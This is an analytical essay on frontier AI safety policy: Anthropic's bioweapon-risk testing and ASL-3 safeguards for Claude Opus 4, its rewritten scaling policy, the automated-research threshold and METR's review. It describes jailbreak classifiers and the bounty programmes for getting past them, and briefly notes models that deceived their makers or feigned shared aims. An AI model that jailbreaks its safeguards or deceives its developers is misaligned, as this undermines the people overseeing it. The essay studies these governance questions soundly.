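These results conflict. Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on one virology task, but its result on the other was inconclusive. On the knowledge questions, it scored slightly below its predecessor's 18. A developer using only that test would have ruled the ability out, though Anthropic thought the scores on questions graded by hand were unreliable.

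The Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 had outscored most virologists, could no longer help Anthropic rule out dangerous capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the previous model, had already scored above the expert average, so another score above it could not distinguish a dangerous model from one that Anthropic had cleared. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* counts this test as an exception among biology benchmarks because models had not yet come close to a perfect score. That makes it useful for tracking progress, but a rule-out test stops being useful once a model that the developer considers safe exceeds its threshold.

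Anthropic also had biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte question Opus 4 over three days as an attacker might. They found substantially more risk than before in some stages of developing a weapon, but the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Some outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

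### Two days to plan a weapon

The planning trial was the test that most closely resembled the threat. Anthropic had argued that a quiz tests a model's knowledge, while the risk depends on how much the model adds to what people can already find on the internet. So in the trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans.

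The control group averaged 25%. The group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model Anthropic released the same day, averaged 42%. Dividing by the control score gives an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

Opus 4 scored just below the 2.8 threshold. To reach it, the group using the model would have had to average 70%, seven points more than it did, and Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points on both groups' averages. With so few people in each group, a slightly stronger set of volunteers could have pushed the result above the threshold. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures.

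The trial also could not have reached the upper bar. The control group scored 25%, and nobody can score more than 100%, so the largest possible uplift was fourfold. Anthropic's alternative bar, a raw gain of 0.8, was also impossible if it means the difference between the scores, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could therefore rule the ability out or leave the question open, but it could not confirm the ability.

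Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out CBRN-3 for Opus 4 and activated ASL-3. It released Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 standard, even though that model's virology scores of 55% and 63.5% also fell between the two bars. This was a judgement based on all the evidence, and others might have decided differently.

Because Opus 4 may have passed one threshold, the policy also required Anthropic to check whether it had passed the next, CBRN-4, which concerns help for state weapons programmes. Anthropic's example was a team of entry-level PhD biologists performing almost as well as a world-class state laboratory with a model's help. An expert who spent two days with Opus 4 found it about as capable as its predecessor in this area. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the rule-out bar. Anthropic judged Opus 4 to be far from CBRN-4.

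### How often to test, and how much margin to leave

Anthropic did not test every model in this depth, but it promised a full assessment when a model had become "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. Either of two triggers was enough. The first was a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines training computation with improvements in the algorithms. A model with four times the effective compute performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training computation. The second trigger was six months' worth of better fine-tuning and prompting, which Anthropic tracked by time because it had no way of measuring the gains. It aimed to finish an assessment within about a month of the trigger.

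A model can cross a threshold between two tests, so each test needs to show that the model is well below it. The policy roughly estimates that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024, including gains made after pretraining. At that rate, it grows by √35, or about 5.9-fold, in six months. If a developer's best model in January has a fifth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold, its best model in July could be past it. The fourfold trigger would not have prompted an earlier test, because it counts only growth in the pretrained model's effective compute. The policy puts that growth at 4.2-fold a year from more computation and 2.8-fold from better algorithms, which together come to only about 3.4-fold in six months.

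The first version of the policy, from 2023, required a sixfold buffer, which almost exactly covers six months at that pace. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024, reasoning that the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The same revision lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because teams that had to test every three months had no time to improve their tests. Both reasons are sensible, but together the changes left a longer interval without a fixed margin to cover it.

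Judgement mostly replaced the number. Testers had to informally forecast how much scores would improve before the next round, and leave a margin in case someone stole or fine-tuned the model in the meantime. If a model was barely below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step.

Under the lead-time rule, the margin must also cover the time needed to build the safeguard. Anthropic had no trend line for biology that would show when to start building, so it used a hint from the previous model.

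### What was ready by May

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was well below the CBRN-3 threshold but had improved somewhat on the proxy tests for weapons capability. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided after that launch to put enhanced protections on its next top model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections working before they were required, and it expected the first version to need fixes.

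About three months passed between the two launches. A developer starting from nothing would probably have struggled to do the work in that time, but Anthropic had started much earlier. It described two-person control over access to model weights in July 2023, ran an earlier bounty programme for attacks on its safeguards in 2024, and published its research on the new filters in January 2025. For some parts of ASL-3, the time from published idea to working safeguard was closer to two years.

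The main addition was the filters, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. These separate language models monitor users' messages and Claude's answers, and block a narrow range of harmful material while the answer is being produced. To build them, Anthropic wrote out which uses were prohibited, which were clearly fine, and which were permissible but close to dangerous. It then had a model generate examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

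The safeguards were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences whatever the question. An attacker who needs months of help needs one of these, because a trick that works only once won't get them through a whole project. Anthropic expected people to find some anyway, so it paid outsiders to report them, ran slower and more accurate checks on past conversations, and planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. Before releasing Opus 4, it ran the bounty programme with the new classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that didn't need them. The programme turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks while a failure would have done little harm.

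Some legitimate scientists need answers that the classifiers block. Anthropic set up a process for vetting organisations. Those that passed could get exemptions from particular blocks but were still subject to monitoring.

These safeguards would not help if someone stole the weights and ran the model without the filters, so Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls. Employees who wanted access to weights had to use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Company computers ran only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, a low enough limit would slow a theft and give security staff time to notice it. These limits were still preliminary in May 2025.

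The policy also set out what would have happened if Anthropic had not started early enough to have the safeguards ready. The company could have used stopgaps, such as blocking all answers in the dangerous field or passing those questions to a weaker model. If no stopgap was good enough, it would have had to withdraw the model or delete the weights, and it could not have trained an equally capable model until its security met the standard.

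### A change to the standard, eight days before launch

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended the security standard it was about to apply. The standard had always excluded some thieves as too difficult to stop, including "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to those systems. Anthropic described the change in its update log as a minor revision to a footnote.

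It argued that the danger behind CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. Only a few employees could steal the weights, so it reasoned that they add little to the total risk. This is fair as an argument about probabilities, but one thief who put the weights on the internet would give everyone an unguarded model, and no later fix could undo that. Outsiders also have little way of judging how many employees fall into the excluded category.

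The timing of the amendment matters regardless of its merits. A threshold set in advance is supposed to bind a developer when meeting it is inconvenient. If the developer can change the standard in the final week, outsiders can't tell whether it met the standard or changed it to fit what it had already done. Anthropic published the amendment and its reasoning, but it wrote both versions of the standard and judged its own compliance with each.

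### OpenAI and Google in the same summer

Four weeks after the release of Opus 4, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) predicted that the company's upcoming models would reach the level it called High. A model at that level could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before settling on sufficient safeguards.

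OpenAI had already put early versions of those safeguards on o3 and other models that it rated below High. They included training models to withhold laboratory detail from the general public, automatic monitors that blocked suspicious answers, and human reviewers for serious cases. OpenAI reported that running the safeguards early had improved the technical systems and exposed problems in the human review process. A speaker quoted in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) set the standard at "near perfection", with people ready to catch what the automatic systems missed.

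The first High rating came within a month. On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user, and activated the High safeguards. The *ChatGPT agent system card* states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen a precautionary approach. OpenAI used the same wording for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

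Fortune (2025) reported that the High rating meant the model could provide meaningful assistance to novices. That is the definition of High, but OpenAI had applied the rating as a precaution and had not found that the model met the definition. If readers take every precautionary rating as proof of danger, and no harm follows, they may give less weight to a later rating that is based on proof.

According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, the biosecurity group SecureBio ran its own tests and attacks on the agent, and OpenAI offered a bounty for getting past the biological safeguards. But a review of the system card, posted the following week and also titled *ChatGPT Agent*, objected that OpenAI had not said whether it had the security controls required for a High rating. The review also called that standard so vague that outsiders could hardly check such a claim.

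Google DeepMind builds the margin into its framework as an early-warning level called an alert threshold. It reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and in August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic took a similar but informal hint from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A formal alert is harder to explain away because the company commits to a score beforehand.

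The three companies made similar decisions on unequal evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, lists Anthropic's planning trial and finds none for the other six, which include OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's trial involved no laboratory work, and the company was uncertain how much hands-on skill matters.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

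A larger experiment on that question began in June 2025, a month after Anthropic's decision, and its results came out in February 2026. This is the trial whose outcome forecasters had badly overestimated. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports that 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the biological filters turned off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI models.

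The tasks together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless material. The main measure was whether a participant completed three of them: growing human cells, assembling a piece of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal and a stocked laboratory, but no protocol or teacher. They had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

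Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did slightly better on the finer measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks that followed basic pipetting, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have somewhat reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them, but a modest benefit is most likely. The estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32, so the trial provides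 no evidence that the benefit multiplies over a project with several tasks.

This is partly because the models made mistakes that novices couldn't catch. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People in the AI group placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost confidence in the models, while the other group became more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups said YouTube was the most useful resource.

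### Was the caution warranted?

One could make a good case from this trial that Anthropic overreacted. Opus 4 raised people's scores on a written task two and a half times, but the leading models of the same summer made no detectable difference to whether people finished the work in the laboratory. Even the top of the interval, 2.62, is below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, although the two figures measure different things.

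But the trial was so small that it would probably have missed a doubling in the number of amateurs who can build a virus, which is what a policy like Anthropic's exists to prevent. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but only about a third as many did. With so few successes, they calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

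The participants also differed from the attacker in the threat model. They worked for eight weeks, about 156 hours each, while CBRN-3 allows up to a year. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. They took part for an hourly wage and a bonus, and their average result is little guide to what the most determined one in a thousand could do. In other ways the trial was easier than an attacker's task, since participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, and point out that newer models make fewer errors with DNA sequences.

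The trial doesn't vindicate Anthropic either. It doesn't show that Opus 4 could have enabled an amateur to cross the threshold, and it is evidence against the larger claims about how much models of that period could help beginners. No one has shown that the classifiers stopped an attack, and an outsider couldn't tell whether they had stopped one or no one had attempted one.

The timing of the evidence also matters. In May 2025 Anthropic had a result close to its threshold in a paper-based trial, a virology score above another threshold, and reports from testers that they had seen something new. The best laboratory evidence came nine months later and did not settle the question. Waiting for it would have meant selling the model with weaker safeguards for nine months or keeping it off the market for that long.

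The decision depends mostly on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If Opus 4 was harmless, Anthropic had spent money on unneeded security, slowed the model moderately, and blocked some legitimate questions from biologists. It could undo all of this, and it reserved the right to remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. If Opus 4 was dangerous and had been released without safeguards, nobody could have taken back the help it had already given. The precaution therefore looks reasonable even if the probability of danger was low. The argument is weaker for more burdensome measures, such as withholding a model altogether, and it would justify almost anything if nobody had to estimate the size of the risk.

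Safeguards adopted because tests were inconclusive also need some test before they can be lifted, a drawback the companies' accounts leave out. The planning trial could not have confirmed the ability, the virology benchmark could no longer rule it out, and even the largest laboratory trial was too small to do either. Unless tests improve, the safeguards will stay on by default.

### The next biological threshold

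Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy in February 2026, and its system cards since then describe the next threshold, CB-2, as concerning help with novel chemical or biological weapons. CBRN-3 had concerned help that would let amateurs produce any working weapon. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that neither model had crossed CB-2, but acknowledged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help attackers who were already well resourced. In May 2025, the company had found Opus 4 to be far from the level at which a model helps expert teams. A year later, it was again relying on a judgement that the help a model could give such people, though real, fell short of the threshold.

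## Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy of February 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to work out how it would recognise each new level of danger before its models got there, and to pause if the safeguards for that level were not ready. Anthropic was acting on this promise when it put its ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had already dropped the commitment to work out how to recognise each level in advance in March 2025, and it dropped most of the commitment to pause in February 2026. Less than nine months later, it told investors that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

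### The promise and its revisions, 2023 to 2025

The 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels and the protections each one required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic later described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

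The company also committed to defining the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The pause depended on this commitment, because a developer that hasn't defined the tests for level 4 cannot tell when it has reached that level without the safeguards.

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed how it would decide when the pledge applied. Instead of relying on tests specified in advance, it would have to show that each model was far enough below the thresholds, a rule it later applied to Opus 4. It reasoned that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also published a non-binding description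 of the safeguards it planned for ASL-3, seven months before it switched them on.

By 2024 Anthropic also believed that it had set one of its thresholds too low. Its first policy had required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for models able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Anthropic now thought that these abilities, at the level it first specified, did not call for ASL-3, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. People who write thresholds years ahead will sometimes get them wrong, which is a good reason to allow revisions.

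Letting a company revise its own rules is also risky. In the same update, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, left out some basic elicitation techniques, and run tests in one field that were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that none of these had created more than minimal risk, which seems fair. But in three of the four cases, its response included changing or clarifying the rule.

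In March 2025, about eight weeks before ASL-3 came into use, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level in advance. It explained that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This made little immediate difference for biology, because the same update added the threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and Anthropic tested Opus 4 against it. But from then on, Anthropic was free to reach a new level without having defined the tests for the next one.

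### What version 3.0 put in place of the pause

By February 2026 Anthropic was struggling to apply its threshold for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the company would have to identify the main ways the model might pursue harmful goals of its own and explain how it had dealt with them. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

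Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations can be much stricter than Anthropic's own plans, and the company says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of request. It recommends that the industry adopt protections that would stop even well-funded and well-staffed attackers, probably including security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, a research institute.

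Anthropic also stopped listing the safeguards that future levels would require, because it had found such lists too rigid. Under the new policy, a developer should instead make a strong argument that the risk is under control. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not yet be very specific about the tests or protections that future models would need, and that two developers might disagree about what makes a good argument.

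The rewritten policy keeps a narrower commitment to pause. It calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has built or is about to build such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. In all other cases, Anthropic can choose whether to pause.

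The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are explicitly not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports the outcome of one goal. In February 2026, the company set out to develop an internal method of finding ways past its biological and chemical filters that would match or beat everyone in its bounty programmes combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by its deadline of 1 January 2027. It declared the goal met on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological filters since April. This is useful preparation for more skilled attackers, although Anthropic assessed the result itself.

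Anthropic must also publish a risk report on its models and protections every three to six months. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that other developers create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report too. Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

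Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it stated explicitly that it could pause even when the policy did not require it to, and it let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In July it began limiting fully unredacted risk reports, which all staff with regular clearance could previously read, to a group of at least 200 employees.

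### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the total risk depends on what every leading developer does. Suppose a company pauses for six months and its nearest rival is three months behind. The rival catches up halfway through, so the pause delays more capable models by three months. If the rival has weaker safeguards, the most capable model is then less well guarded than it would have been without the pause. Anthropic also feared that a careful developer that fell behind could no longer do safety research on the best models.

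Some protections are also beyond what one company can provide alone. For automated AI research, Anthropic recommends defences that would hold even against attackers backed by the most capable states. It thinks the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether each argument is good enough, perhaps under national laws. Supporters of the original approach had hoped that company promises would lead to rules for everyone, but governments were much less willing to slow AI than those supporters had expected.

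Karnofsky defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was binding.

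The argument against pausing alone is reasonable, but every developer can make it. If each one keeps going because the others will, nobody pauses, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. Anthropic's remaining pause commitments are meant to address this, but they depend on strong evidence about competitors' models and safeguards, much of which competitors keep private. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones race ahead, had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise in anticipation, so nobody found out whether a pause would have influenced other companies or governments.

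### Whether a promise binds if its author can change it

Critics answer that a promise to pause doesn't bind a company that can revise it once pausing would require a sacrifice. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included version 3 in his complaints about Anthropic because it abandons the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if the company cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that chief executive Dario Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its aggressive biological filtering and the delay of its Mythos model. These are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices without being forced to, but outsiders still can't be sure it will do so again.

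Karnofsky is right that the policy's text always allowed Anthropic to revise it, but people relied on the promise. One critic recalls Anthropic employees repeatedly describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Anyone who, because of that assurance, chose to work there or decided not to campaign for stricter laws has a fair complaint, even if Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure.

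A proposal for "retroactive if-then commitments" is meant to address promises that shift as the danger approaches. Developers would adopt the protections they would have promised if they had written their commitments several years ago. According to the proposal, many people in 2020 would have said that developers should pause if a model seemed to deceive its makers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done such things or come close, so under the proposal developers should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right protections and the developers have put them in place. They should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, without arguing over whether it strictly met the condition.

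This would be a useful check on people who have grown used to behaviour that once alarmed them. But a promise that nobody wrote is hard to enforce, because each side can imagine a different one. Early thresholds can also be wrong. Anthropic decided that its threshold for self-copying models was too strict, though it was also the company that the threshold would have constrained.

Critics also think that work on company promises drew talent and attention away from laws that would slow AI directly, such as liability for harm or limits on building data centres. GovAI, however, says the frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The promises also had some effect inside Anthropic, which credits the policy with forcing it to finish difficult safety work. The 2025 biological safeguards are one example. A revisable promise can therefore get a safeguard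 built, but it gives outsiders much less reason to believe that the company will stop if the safeguard isn't ready.

### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

If AI does much of the work of building better AI, dangerous abilities of every kind may arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for each. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research.

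To declare a dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Further acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

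Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. A year at double that rate would bring roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

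Anthropic has had trouble wording this threshold. In February 2026 the policy referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year, which readers could take to mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. In April Anthropic specified faster progress. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This last change makes sense if the worry is runaway acceleration, but it took effect on 8 July, a week before the assessment date of Anthropic's next risk report.

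In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Even if the ratings are accurate, the 26% share does not measure how much AI has sped up progress. If it is a share of working time, and Claude does its part instantly while people do the rest at their old pace, the work would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude's help with the work that people lead could raise that figure, and shortages of computing power could lower it.

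### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

In its public *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible.

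METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private report's figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

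METR published a broader study the same day, based on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If these estimates were even roughly right, a very large gain in productivity had only about doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic had drawn this distinction between productivity and progress in April.

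An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the true figure is above 2. Outsiders could learn even less, because much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

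According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drove the acceleration would hurt the company commercially and show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His second reason is a good one if acceleration is the danger, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

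Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Zinner compared the filings it submitted to the US securities regulator. On 2 November the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in its report on the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. In a filing on 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The last two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the expected pace of research.

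Proactive planning requires acting on a forecast. Benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them has been done, and Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not publish which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

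### What Anthropic did next

Under its policy for this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It would systematically test whether its models have harmful tendencies, and improve its internal attacks on its own safeguards. Some of this work was under way before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and in October it declared that it had met its goal for finding jailbreaks.

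It is less clear whether meeting the threshold triggered the remaining commitment to pause. That commitment applies only if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, but the company declared the threshold met based on its pace and did not name a model. The commitment also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close. Amodei has said that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic could probably have continued without breaking its policy.

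*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said that the company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same essay as announcing a pause in general release. That is a different measure, because a company can train a model and use it internally without releasing it.

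The delay is evidence that Anthropic would sometimes slow down even after dropping its pledge. But Anthropic chose the delay's length and conditions itself, and could have shortened or skipped it without breaking a promise. Others wanted far more from the company. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, had criticised Anthropic earlier in November for racing towards AI that can build itself.

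### How complete the other companies' plans are

Shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic's plan was the most complete of its kind, but it still had large gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each company on every criterion, with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere had the lowest at 8%.

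Most of the 12 companies could have improved a lot by copying each other, since a company that adopted the best practices found among them would have scored 54%. Some low scores were perhaps inevitable in such a young industry.

| Part of the plan | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
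| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, which is a serious weakness in plans for future abilities. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most left themselves discretion over whether to pause. Plans for a loss of control over AI mostly described research still to be done. Stelling and colleagues also warned that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry. Two months later, Anthropic made its commitments to pause depend on its competitors.

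These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and the scoring involved judgement. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification, but the scores don't show that most companies later loosened their thresholds. The researchers noted that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat when a company doesn't publish a list of changes and its reasons for them. Anthropic publishes such a list, so its retreat is easier to trace than most.

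Some of these plans now have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. These fines give companies a reason to keep their written promises, but also to promise less. Anthropic keeps a separate document for such legal requirements, and Calvin objects that the document contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally.

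## Claude Mythos Preview: holding a model back so that defenders can prepare

When Amodei defended Anthropic, he listed the delay of its Mythos model among the company's sacrifices for safety. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had trained Claude Mythos Preview but did not plan to make it generally available. It said the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source groups access so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not previously published a system card for a model it was not selling.

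Anthropic had sold Opus 4 to everyone and filtered its answers, but it limited who could use Mythos Preview.

### What Anthropic found

An attacker needs two skills to break into a system through its software. The first is finding a vulnerability, a flaw that makes the software do something its developers never intended. The second is writing an exploit, a working method of using that flaw.

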